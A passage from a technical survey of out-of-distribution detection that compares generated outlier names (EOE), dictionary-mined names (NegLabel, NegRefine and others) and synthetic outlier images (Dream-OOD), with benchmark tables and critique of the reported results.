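The strongest evidence for EOE comes from ImageNet-1K. Averaged over four outlier sets, EOE lowered FPR95 to 30.09%, from 42.77% with MCM. MaxLogit did much worse, at 69.08%. Adding names also helped more than switching to a larger version of CLIP, which lowered MCM's FPR95 only to 38.10%. But the gains from adding names varied greatly between the outlier sets.

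| Outliers | MCM | EOE |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 30.92% | 12.29% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.59% | 20.40% |
| Places (scenes) | 44.71% | 30.16% |
| Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% |

Cao and colleagues print a list of 300 names that GPT-3.5 generated for this task, and the list explains the pattern. Nearly all the names are landscapes, weather or flowers, such as "waterfall", "misty forest scene" and "sunflower field", so they suit photographs of scenes and plants. None resembles "striped" or "woven", so texture images match none of them well. The penalty still applies to known images, and increasing it makes textures harder to detect, with an FPR95 of 75.04% at $\beta = 1$.

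The same gap appears with house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, EOE's AUROC against them was 88.78%, slightly below MCM's 89.96%. Fort and colleagues, using a different version of CLIP, had reached 99.67% with only the word "number".

The list also repeats the same run of about fifty names several times, so it contains far fewer than 300 different ones. It includes "hot air balloon", "underwater coral reef" and "volcanic eruption", which are false outliers that exact matching can't catch because the ImageNet-1K classes are named balloon, coral reef and volcano.

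A few false outliers hardly affect the overall result when there are a thousand known classes. The threshold already allows the detector to reject 5% of known images, and the images from a handful of classes fit within that 5%. But a detector could therefore reject most photographs of balloons and still keep 95% of known images overall. FPR95 may not show this problem, so a developer should check the rejection rate for each class.

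### The effect of the prompt and the language model

Cao and colleagues compared prompts and language models on three difficult tests. Two use ImageNet-1K as the known data and take their outliers from textures and from NINCO, a set of images that people checked by hand to exclude known classes. The third is the food test. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Source of the names | Average FPR95 |
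|---|---|
| No generated names (MCM) | 60.21% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for unrelated classes | 60.64% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for classes that look different | 57.98% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for classes that look similar | 56.37% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55.09% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.71% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.39% |
| GPT-4 | 54.24% |

Asking for similar-looking classes worked best, as intended, and asking for unrelated ones was no better than adding no names. Oddly, asking for classes that look different brought more than half of the gain from asking for similar ones. The worked examples in the prompts may have blurred the comparison, because the printed near-outlier prompts all use the same answers for a water jug (trumpets, helmets and rucksacks) but present them as similar in one version and dissimilar in another.

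The choice of language model made little difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were only 2.1 points apart, and GPT-4 wasn't always better. Its AUROC on NINCO was 74.96%, compared with 76.93% for GPT-3.5. Mixtral, an open model, had the best result on food at 33.48%, which was 4.5 points better than GPT-3.5 but still 22 points worse than using the true names.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether newer ones would propose better names. The narrow range of results suggests that knowledge of more classes isn't enough. GPT-4's vocabulary surely included "striped", but the prompt asks for things that look like the broad categories in ImageNet-1K, so a model that follows it well is unlikely to name textures.

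Claude 2 declined to process a list as long as ImageNet-1K, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, didn't keep to the required answer format. Both had done better than GPT-3.5 on the ten everyday classes, with a lower FPR95.

### More names can make detection worse

On ImageNet-1K, FPR95 was 33.36% with 100 names, 32.94% with 300 and 30.09% with 500. Most of the improvement from 300 to 500 names came from plants, probably because the longer list happened to contain names that suited them. The number of names mattered less in the fine-grained tests, where the averages were 62.23%, 61.83% and 60.52%.

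The two near tests went in opposite directions.

| Names per known class | Ten everyday classes known | Twenty similar classes known |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 5.00% | 17.40% |
| 1 | 7.40% | 9.40% |
| 3 | 4.20% | 13.93% |
| 10 | 3.63% | 16.20% |

When the ten everyday classes were known, detection was worse than MCM with one name per class and best with ten. When the twenty similar classes were known, one name per class worked best and almost all of the gain disappeared at ten. This is probably because the twenty classes include close relatives, such as the spotted salamander, the common newt and the eft (a young newt). The more lookalikes the model suggests for each class, the more likely it is to produce "salamander", which describes known classes.

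Cao and colleagues had to deal with this problem in their main results. For the twenty similar classes, they removed every generated name with a cosine similarity above 85% to a known name, because too many known images were matching the generated names. They don't mention this filter for any other test. It should catch many synonyms that exact matching misses but, like the similarity check for chatbot intents, it can also remove real near outliers.

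A developer could look for false outliers more directly by running known images through the detector and seeing which generated names they match best. If hundreds of salamander photographs match "amphibian", the developer should remove that name. This check can reuse some of the images that set the threshold, so it needs no outliers.

### Near outliers at scale, and sketches

The earlier tests on near outliers have only ten or twenty known classes. Cao and colleagues also tested near outliers with all thousand ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes, using NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of difficult unseen classes.

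| Outliers | MCM FPR95 | EOE FPR95 | MCM AUROC | EOE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 88.71% | 85.99% | 64.69% | 66.36% |
| NINCO | 79.40% | 73.63% | 74.27% | 76.93% |

EOE improved on MCM in both tests, but it still accepts about three quarters or more of the outliers, so it is not much use as a detector here. There are no results with true names for these sets, so we can't tell whether better names would help. But a list made up mostly of sunsets and waterfalls is a poor match for outliers chosen to resemble a thousand animals and objects.

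EOE did much better than MCM on known classes in an unfamiliar style. When black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet-1K classes replaced the photographs, MCM's FPR95 on the four far sets rose from 42.77% to 70.13%. With the same generated names as before, EOE's rose from 30.09% to 42.94%. This is encouraging for inputs such as the pencil sketch of a garbage truck, but the result is optimistic because FPR95 uses a threshold that keeps 95% of the sketches. A threshold chosen on photographs might reject many more of them.

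### When the developer or the model knows too little

Choosing between the three prompts requires some idea of which outliers will turn up. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and tried the far prompt on every task. In the near tests, its average FPR95 was 8.44%, slightly better than the near prompt's 9.07%, so the choice isn't important there. In the fine-grained tests, using the far prompt raised the average from 60.52% to 65.33%, which is worse than MaxLogit. For cats and dogs it was 67.27%, worse even than MCM. The benefit in fine-grained tests therefore depends on knowing to expect unseen breeds or species and prompting the language model for them.

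The method also needs a language model with useful information about the known classes, which it may lack for a company's internal part numbers or the categories of a narrow medical speciality. Cao and colleagues suggest asking the model whether it understands the classes and falling back on MCM if the answer is no. They also suggest describing unfamiliar classes in the prompt. The first remedy depends on the model answering accurately, and the paper reports no experiment on either.

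A language model can also be wrong about familiar classes. *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) prompts a language model to describe each known class by its shape, size, colour and parts, which gives the detector more information than the class name alone. Some descriptions contain hallucinations, which are false details stated as facts, and using all the descriptions indiscriminately makes detection worse. The paper therefore generates several descriptions of each class and uses their consistency to estimate which ones are reliable. This can catch occasional errors, but not errors the model repeats every time.

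EOE is less exposed to such errors because it uses only names, and an error about a zebra's colour doesn't change the word "zebra". The fine-grained prompt is riskier because a request for 500 more bird species may well produce invented names, or different names for birds already on the list. If the list contains "cardinal", exact matching won't remove "northern cardinal".

### Showing the model pictures

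A class name can also be ambiguous. ImageNet-1K has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a text-only model can't distinguish them by name. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. For near outliers, the paper's system, MM-OOD, gives the model pictures of the known classes and a text prompt to identify potential outliers. For far outliers, the system first gets proposals from text alone, then generates pictures of them and prompts the model again with both.

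MM-OOD's pictures show either the known classes or classes it has proposed, so, like EOE, it depends on predicting which unseen classes will appear. ZOC generates names from the test image, so it can respond to an unanticipated texture or house number if its generator can produce suitable words. However, this requires an extra model run for every image, and the candidate names change each time. With a fixed list, a developer can read all 500 names before using the detector and delete unsuitable ones, such as "hot air balloon".

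## NegLabel and its successors: choosing outlier names from a dictionary

A dictionary is less likely than GPT-3.5 to leave out a whole category, such as textures. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, which takes 10,000 outlier names from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. NegLabel needs no language model or training.

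### Choosing and scoring ten thousand names

NegLabel considers only WordNet's nouns and adjectives, of which there are tens of thousands. CLIP's text network turns each word into a vector, and NegLabel measures how far this vector is from those of the known class names $y_1, \dots, y_K$. The distance of a word $w$ from the whole list is

$$d(w) = \text{5th percentile of } \{-\cos(w, y_1), \dots, -\cos(w, y_K)\}$$

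NegLabel ranks dictionary words by the 5th percentile of their distances to the known class names and keeps the 10,000 words with the largest values. With a thousand known classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the fiftieth-closest name. Jiang and colleagues preferred it to the distance to the closest name so that a few unusual class names wouldn't distort the ranking. Using the closest name instead raised FPR95 only slightly, from 25.40% to 26.81%.

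The score is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the known names. If $s_i(x)$ is the image's similarity to known name $i$ and $n_j(x)$ its similarity to outlier name $j$, then

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so a similarity of 0.30 counts about 7.4 times as much as one of 0.28. At a temperature of 1 it would count only 1.02 times as much, and thousands of poor matches would outweigh a good one. Jiang and colleagues show this with an oracle comparison on ImageNet-1K, using the true names of the outlier classes. FPR95 was 14.69% at a temperature of 0.01 and 64.20% at 1, which is worse than MCM, a method that uses no outlier names.

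NegLabel adds up an image's similarity to all the known names, which helps when CLIP matches the image to several known classes. For one ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume, CLIP's best match is "great white shark", but "husky" and "Alaskan malamute" are also close matches. MCM gives such an image a low score because no single name stands out, whereas NegLabel's score doesn't depend on which known names the image matches. This probably explains why NegLabel performs well on black-and-white sketches of the known classes, where its FPR95 was 27.42%, compared with 70.13% for MCM and 42.94% for EOE.

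With 10,000 outlier names, some will match a known image by accident. NegLabel therefore splits the names into 100 groups of 100, computes a score with each group and averages the results. Suppose a photograph of a beach, which is a known class, gives the known names a total of 1 and each group of outlier names a total of 0.05, except for one group that totals 55 because of a chance match. A photograph of an outlier gives the known names a total of 1 and each group 0.5. Without groups, the beach scores 1/(1 + 4.95 + 55) = 0.016 and the outlier 1/(1 + 50) = 0.020, so the outlier wrongly scores higher. With groups, the beach scores 0.943 and the outlier 0.667. In the experiments, grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, and the number of groups hardly mattered.

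### What the results depend on

NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.40% on ImageNet-1K and the usual four outlier sets, compared with 43.93% for MCM in the same paper. The next table compares the words farthest from the known names with random WordNet words.

| Number of words | FPR95, farthest words | FPR95, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
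| 2,000 | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

Using only the hundred words farthest from the known classes does not help detect outliers. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words are also far from the outliers, so no image matches them. Every image then gets nearly all its similarity from the known names, and the score cannot separate outliers from known classes. Ranking by distance helps only with about 2,000 words or more, and beyond 10,000 the additional words are too close to the known classes.

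A thousand random words, chosen without looking at the known classes, lowered FPR95 by 8 points compared with MCM. Much of NegLabel's benefit therefore comes from having many varied names, though selecting them lowers FPR95 by about another 9 points at 10,000 words.

The kind of word also matters. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with English Wikipedia titles, average FPR95 rose to 47.78%, and on textures it rose from 43.56% to 86.68%. Another word list, restricted to nouns and adjectives, gave an FPR95 of 50.11% on textures. Wikipedia titles probably did worse there because few of them are adjectives that describe textures, such as "striped".

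The wording around each name had an even larger effect than the selection. Jiang and colleagues put every name into the phrase "The nice …". Replacing it with "A photo of a …", the usual choice for CLIP, raised average FPR95 from 25.40% to 36.78%. They compared these phrases on the same four outlier sets as in their main results, so 25.40% is somewhat optimistic for a new task.

### The argument for using many names

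Jiang and colleagues support the long list with a simplified model. Suppose a detector only counts how many of the $M$ outlier names match an image. Each name matches a known image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other names. The counts then follow binomial distributions, which are close to bell curves when $M$ is large. If the detector accepts images with low counts and sets its limit to keep 95% of known images, the share of outliers it accepts is

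$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2 - p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term with $\sqrt{M}$ grows with the number of names, so FPR95 falls. For example, let each name match 2% of known images and 3% of outliers. FPR95 is then 31% with 1,000 names, 10% with 2,000 and practically zero with 10,000. A tiny difference per name is enough if there are many names, just as many tosses reveal a slightly biased coin.

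Real results improve much more slowly, from 36.14% to 25.40% over the same range, because the assumptions fail. Matches are correlated, so an image that matches "fern" will probably match "bracken" too, and the second word adds little evidence. Known images also differ in their chance of matching. A beach photograph may match hundreds of place names while a photograph of a stapler matches none, and adding more place names only makes the beach look more like an outlier.

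The model also holds only if $p_1$ stays below $p_2$ as the list grows. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that later words are less useful or overlap with earlier ones, and that FPR95 rises if the added words match known images better than they match outliers. When they tested a detector that only counts matches, as in the model, its AUROC was 78.12%. That is well above guessing, so the counts carry information, but far below the full method's 94.21%.

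### Why distance is a poor test of meaning

A good outlier name must not describe any known class and should match some outliers. Distance between text vectors is only loosely related to either property.

A word can be far from most known class names and still name a kind of known class. "Blue-eyed African daisy" is close to "daisy" and perhaps a few other flowers, but far from most of the thousand ImageNet classes, which are largely animals and objects. The 5th percentile ignores roughly the fifty closest names, including "daisy". Distance to the closest name wouldn't reliably identify false outliers either, because "pony" and "zebra" are both close to "horse", but only "pony" is a false outlier.

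The selection also compares words only with other words, whereas the detector compares them with images. "Costa Rica" and "beach" mean quite different things, but CLIP's training data probably includes many photographs of beaches with "Costa Rica" in the caption.

Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, found both kinds of error among the images that such detectors wrongly reject. One ImageNet photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP tends to prefer the more specific of two correct names, so a subcategory can easily score higher than the known class it belongs to. A photograph of a beach had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "costa rica", although it wasn't taken there. At NegLabel's temperature, that difference gives "costa rica" 55 times the weight of "beach". Grouping the outlier names protects against one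 such match, but not against place names scattered through every group.

### Filtering the list with a language model

NegRefine starts from the list of outlier names used by CSP, an earlier extension of NegLabel. CSP combines WordNet's adjectives with general words such as "area", "creature" and "item" to make broad names like "pinnate-leaved item", each of which can match many outliers.

The open language model Qwen2.5-14B then checks whether each name on the list is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten known classes closest to it in CLIP's text space. A name that meets either condition is removed. The check takes tens of thousands of short queries but runs only once for each list of known classes. Three other open models gave almost the same results, with average FPR95 between 30.04% and 30.26%.

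The proper-noun check removed 1,749 names, about a fifth of the list, including "budapest" and "golden gate bridge". Ansari and colleagues argue that removing proper nouns does no harm, because a picture of Tobago will also match "island". The subcategory check removed only 307 names, such as "tandoor" (a kind of stove) and "morchella" (a kind of mushroom).

A language model is still useful here because WordNet is inconsistent about which words are subcategories of others. It puts "african daisy" and "daisy" on the same level, and it lists some mushrooms under "fungus" and others under "fungus genus". Asking a language model the same question could also remove false outliers such as "hot air balloon" from EOE's lists.

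### Images that match several names

Some images of known classes match a valid outlier name more closely than their own class name. One ImageNet photograph shows a bee on a flower. Its similarity is 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower", so the detector rejects the image even though "bee" is a known class. No filter should remove "tickseed sunflower", because that flower is not among the known classes.

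NegRefine handles these images by joining the two names. The text "bee and tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 0.344, higher than either name alone, which suggests that the bee really is in the picture. For each image, the method takes the five best known names and the five best outlier names, forms all 25 pairs and computes

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{c_{ij}(x)/\tau}}{e^{c_{ij}(x)/\tau} + e^{n_j(x)/\tau}}$$

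where $c_{ij}(x)$ is the image's similarity to the joined text. The final score is NegLabel's score plus twice this value.

If joining the names changes nothing, the fraction is 0.5. For two known images that the method rescued, the similarity rose by 0.062 and 0.048, for fractions of 0.998 and 0.992. For an outlier, it rose by 0.016, for a fraction of 0.83. Even an irrelevant known name can raise the similarity somewhat, so the method depends on a clearly larger rise when the known object is present.

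Ansari and colleagues tested on iNaturalist and three hand-checked datasets, because many images in the usual scene and texture datasets belong to ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO is the hardest of the four.

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 52.59% | 86.04% | 79.33% |
| NegLabel | 35.11% | 89.33% | 68.70% |
| CSP | 34.47% | 89.97% | 68.65% |
| CSP with filtering | 31.88% | 90.95% | 65.93% |
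| CSP with joined names | 31.70% | 91.35% | 63.57% |
| NegRefine (both) | 30.12% | 91.79% | 61.96% |

Filtering and joining each lowered average FPR95 by nearly 3 points, and using both lowered it by 4.35. With joined names already in use, removing the 307 subcategories lowered it by 0.88 points, and removing the 1,749 proper nouns lowered it by 0.61. Per name, subcategories did about eight times as much harm as proper nouns. This makes sense because a subcategory is certain to match some known images, while most proper nouns probably match hardly any.

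The repairs help most when the known classes are numerous and varied. When ten everyday classes were known and the twenty similar classes were outliers, NegRefine's FPR95 was 3.89%, slightly worse than CSP's 3.30%. When the known classes were all types of car, bird, pet or dish, all three dictionary methods made almost no errors against far outliers. On NINCO, NegRefine still accepts more than three in five outliers.

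### Subtracting the related words

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, try to correct for false outliers without finding them. They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the words is related to the known classes and the rest is not. For any image, the average of $e^{\text{similarity}/\tau}$ over the dictionary is then a weighted average of the related and unrelated parts. Solving for the unrelated part gives

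$$\text{mean}_{\text{unrelated}} = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{dictionary}} - \pi \cdot \text{mean}_{\text{related}}}{1 - \pi}$$

Suppose 10% of the dictionary words are related to the known classes, and a photograph of a known class might give a mean of 1.0 over the whole dictionary and 4.0 over the related words. The unrelated mean is then (1.0 − 0.4)/0.9, or about 0.67. With 25 known names that also average 4.0 and a group of 100 dictionary words, the uncorrected score is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.50. The corrected score is 100/(100 + 67) = 0.60, because the related words are left out of the dictionary average. For an outlier with the same dictionary mean, but a mean of 0.5 for both the related words and the known names, the score falls slightly, from 0.111 to 0.106.

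This requires knowing the share. Other fields estimate such shares from labelled examples, but this method has no training data, so Peng and colleagues treat the share as a setting and use 50%. With the means from the example, a share of 50% would give an unrelated mean of (1.0 − 2.0)/0.5 = −2.0. An average of positive numbers can't be negative, but the published formula has no lower limit to prevent this. The method also assumes that the same share suits every group of words.

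The related mean also has to be estimated. Nobody has a list of the related words, so Peng and colleagues make stand-ins by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the known class names. Each stand-in is almost identical to the original name, so the subtraction uses no information about African daisies or Costa Rica.

If the stand-ins were exact copies, the correction couldn't change the order of any two images within a group of words. Let $a$ be an image's mean over the $K$ known names and $q$ its mean over the $m$ dictionary words in the group. The scores before and after the correction are

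$$\frac{Ka}{Ka + mq} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{Ka}{Ka + m\,\dfrac{q - \pi a}{1 - \pi}}$$

Both scores depend only on the ratio $a/q$, and both rise with it as long as the denominator stays positive. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so neither would change. Any gain must come from the noise, from averaging over groups or from a different choice of words. Peng and colleagues report stable results over a wide range of shares, as we would expect if the subtraction has little effect.

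The method keeps the 12,000 words with the closest neighbours in the dictionary, as the most representative ones, rather than the words farthest from the known classes. This selection ignores the known classes. Average FPR95 on the usual four sets was 22.37%, compared with NegLabel's 25.40%, and AUROC rose from 94.21% to 94.52%. FPR95 also improved with two other word lists and three other versions of CLIP. The gain over NegLabel looks real, and the new word selection may well be responsible for most of it, but the main experiments don't test the selection without the subtraction. The results tables also leave out CSP and NegRefine, and the outlier sets are the older ones, so it isn't clear which method is best.

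### Generated names against mined names

Published results are available for both EOE and NegLabel on several tests. The table gives their FPR95. NegLabel's result on NINCO comes from Ansari and colleagues.

| Known classes | Outliers | EOE | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist (plants) | 12.29% | 1.91% |
| ImageNet-1K | SUN (scenes) | 20.40% | 20.53% |
| ImageNet-1K | Places (scenes) | 30.16% | 35.59% |
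| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 57.53% | 43.56% |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 73.63% | 68.70% |
| Ten everyday classes | Twenty similar classes | 4.20% | 5.10% |
| Twenty similar classes | Ten everyday classes | 13.93% | 4.60% |

MCM's average on the first four sets differs by only about a point between the two papers, so the setups are probably similar. NegLabel does better on plants and textures, where a dictionary has plenty of suitable words. On scenes, EOE matches or beats NegLabel with only 500 names, most of which describe scenes. The last row is less certain, because Ansari and colleagues got 11.60% when they ran NegLabel on that test. ImageNet also takes its classes from WordNet, so in the last two tests the dictionary certainly contains the names of the outliers, though the distance ranking may discard them. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair when the dictionary is large enough.

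This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because EOE also uses a different score, a different temperature and a twentieth as many names. The phrase around each name matters too. With "A photo of a …", NegLabel's average would be worse than EOE's 30.09%.

*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compares the two sources of names within one system. The task is object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The detector also has to recognise when a box contains something that isn't on its list of classes. The system builds mainly on YOLO-World, which compares regions of a picture with class names given as text, much as CLIP does for whole images.

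NegAS gives GPT-4o the known class names, and GPT-4o proposes more than 200 objects that look similar but differ in meaning. NegAS keeps the proposals that CLIP finds visually similar to pictures of the known classes, ranks them by distance from the closest known name, and keeps the 20 farthest. Using the closest name discards "school bus" when bus is a known class, whereas NegLabel's 5th percentile could let it through. Unlike NegLabel, NegAS needs pictures of the known classes for its visual filter.

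During training, the outlier names highlight parts of the background that may contain unlisted objects, and the detector learns to give known classes low scores there. At test time, a box's score is its best match with a known name minus its best match with an outlier name. With the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC as known classes, NegAS lowered FPR95 from 21.3% to 9.9% on outliers from COCO, and from 48.8% to 23.3% on those from OpenImages. Tuning YOLO-World's text prompts on the known classes alone had already lowered these rates to 13.9% and 47.0%.

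The next table shows what happens when WordNet words, chosen by NegLabel's procedure, replace GPT-4o's proposals.

| Number of names | COCO, GPT-4o | COCO, WordNet | OpenImages, GPT-4o | OpenImages, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 12.7% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 13.7% | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 15.5% | 12.0% | 38.2% | 40.8% |

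Zhang and colleagues emphasise the row with 20 names, where generated names win by 19 points on OpenImages. With any other number of names, that advantage is between 2.6 and 5.4 points. The OpenImages result for generated names improves by 17 points when the list grows from 10 to 20 names, then worsens by 15 at 30, so the 20-name result probably owes a lot to a lucky selection. On COCO, the two sources are about equal until 30 names, where WordNet is ahead. Even at 20 names, WordNet had the slightly better AUROC on COCO (96.6% against 95.9%).

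The test also puts the dictionary at a disadvantage because it stops at 30 names. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the hundred farthest WordNet words were useless, and the method needed thousands to work well. The test supports using a language model when the list has to be short, but it doesn't show that generated names would beat a dictionary of 10,000 words.

Names generated separately for each test image did much worse than either. Jiang and colleagues updated ZOC by having a multimodal model, LLaVA, describe every image, then using ChatGPT to remove words similar to the known classes. This version had an FPR95 of 85.19% on ImageNet-1K. Descriptions of images from known classes still produce false outlier names, such as "dog" for an Alaskan malamute, and the filter may miss some of them.

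### Other ways to improve the names

Outlier Label Exposure, a 2024 method, also starts from a large collection of class names and deals with the synonyms of known classes among them. It condenses the names into a few prototype vectors, so that one bad name has less influence. It then adds vectors between these prototypes and the known classes to cover the near outliers that distant names miss. A 2025 selection method also targets near outliers. A language model names a broader category for each known class and describes its typical background, and the method subtracts the background before comparing the category with WordNet's words.

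LAPT addresses the sensitivity to wording by learning the text around the names instead of using a phrase such as "The nice …". In Peng and colleagues' comparison, it reached an FPR95 of 23.40%, two points better than NegLabel, but it requires training.

All fixed lists share a limit: their text vectors only approximate what actual outliers look like. AdaNeg addresses this by finding likely outliers among the incoming images during use and building additional stand-ins from them. This could help with an outlier that no dictionary word describes well, provided that similar images keep arriving. But if the detector starts by wrongly rejecting photographs of beaches, it may use them as stand-ins for outliers, which would make later beach photographs look even less normal.

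## Dream-OOD and its successors: generating outlier images

An ordinary image classifier can't use the outlier names that EOE and NegLabel give to CLIP, so it needs outlier images or feature vectors. A generator can supply either, but someone must choose how closely they should resemble the known classes.

### Boundary samples and virtual outliers

An early attempt used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train the classifier alongside these two networks. The generator is trained to make realistic pictures, which draws it towards the known data, and to make the classifier's predictions uniform, which draws it away from the middle of any class. Its pictures should therefore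 end up near the edge of the known data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) explains that a weight on the second goal controls how near. The classifier is trained to have low confidence on these pictures, using the same uniform term as outlier exposure, apart from a constant. In a test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues found that outliers from a small square around the known points gave a better boundary than outliers from a large one. They hoped that low confidence at the edge would spread to everything beyond it.

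*VOS* (2022), the visual baseline in Park and colleagues' tests, generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian to each known class and samples from the low-probability regions. The method works for both object detection and classification, but people can't tell by looking at a feature vector whether it still represents a known class. A later method, NPOS, drops the Gaussian assumption and samples around training vectors that lie far from their neighbours.

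### How Dream-OOD makes a picture

Dream-OOD, introduced in *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023), turns such vectors into pictures that people can inspect. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 5 billion captioned pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by vectors that CLIP's text network computes from a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish". Dream-OOD replaces the vector for "jellyfish" with one slightly outside the jellyfish class, so nobody has to describe the outlier in words.

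This works only if vectors computed from photographs are comparable with vectors for class names. Dream-OOD therefore trains an image encoder to match the two. Let $z$ be a photograph's vector, scaled to length 1, and $T(y)$ the fixed vector for class name $y$. The encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log \frac{e^{T(y)\cdot z/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(y_j)\cdot z/t}}\right]$$

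with a temperature $t$ of 0.1. After training, the jellyfish photographs form a compact cluster aligned with the vector for "jellyfish".

Dream-OOD then looks for the edge of each cluster. For every training vector, it measures the distance $d_k$ to the $k$-th nearest training vector. A typical jellyfish photograph has many close neighbours, so its distance is small, while an unusual one has a large distance and probably lies near the edge. Around each edge vector $z_i$, the method draws a set $V_i$ of candidates by adding random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and keeps the candidate farthest from the training data:

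$$v = \underset{v' \in V_i}{\arg\max}\; d_k(v'), \qquad v' \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$$

Stable Diffusion receives $v$, rescaled to the length of the original name vector, and generates the outlier picture.

The classifier then trains on known and generated pictures together. A small network converts the energy score of each picture $x$ into a number $g(x)$, which should be high for known pictures and low for generated ones. The loss is

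$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log(1+e^{g(x')})\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. If $g$ is 2, a known picture adds a penalty of 0.13 and a generated one adds 2.13. At test time, $g$ is the detection score.

For a generated picture, the slope of this loss is $e^g/(1+e^g)$, which is largest when the picture looks most normal. The loss therefore pushes false outliers strongly in the wrong direction, as outlier exposure does. Unlike outlier exposure, it doesn't require equal probabilities for all classes, which may be why Dream-OOD barely reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 (78.94%, compared with 79.04% for ordinary training).

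### Results against feature vectors, names and real images

Du and colleagues generated 100,000 images for each of two benchmarks, one with the classes of CIFAR-100 as the known classes and the other with those of ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet-1K classes. The table gives averages over five outlier sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100. ReAct needs no outliers and only limits abnormally strong signals inside an ordinary classifier.

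| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 80.15% | 76.45% | 48.08% | 90.01% |
| ReAct, no outliers | 77.46% | 78.86% | 41.17% | 91.64% |
| GAN pictures | 87.36% | 69.21% | 85.42% | 66.98% |
| VOS feature vectors | 73.98% | 79.48% | 49.02% | 90.03% |
| NPOS feature vectors | 46.68% | 85.90% | 44.00% | 89.04% |
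| Dream-OOD pictures | 40.31% | 90.15% | 38.76% | 92.02% |

Training with the GAN's outliers did worse than training with none on both benchmarks, and lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 70.12%. Dream-OOD had the best averages, but on ImageNet-100 its FPR95 was only 2.4 points lower than ReAct's. That is a small improvement for about 27 hours of computation, compared with about 8 for ordinary training or VOS.

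Generating feature vectors sometimes worked better than generating images. On ImageNet-100, NPOS had an FPR95 of 8.98% against textures, while Dream-OOD had 53.99%. NPOS was also far better at detecting house numbers with CIFAR-100 as the known data (11.14% against 58.75%). On photographs of places, Dream-OOD improved on NPOS by almost 20 points and on ReAct by about 5. Du and colleagues emphasise the gain over NPOS, which they call the best baseline, although ReAct did better than NPOS on that set.

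Du and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in ImageNet-100. Training on these pictures gave an AUROC of 87.84% on ImageNet-100, slightly below what the softmax score achieves without any outliers. Most of these classes are probably too distant from the known ones for their pictures to improve the boundary, although the list of names would be very useful to CLIP.

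On CIFAR-100, training on 300,000 cleaned web images gave an FPR95 of 54.32% and an AUROC of 91.34%. With a third as many images, Dream-OOD's FPR95 was 14 points better and its AUROC about a point worse. In this comparison, synthetic images roughly matched real ones, which GAN-generated images and noise had failed to do in 2018.

### How far from the class to sample

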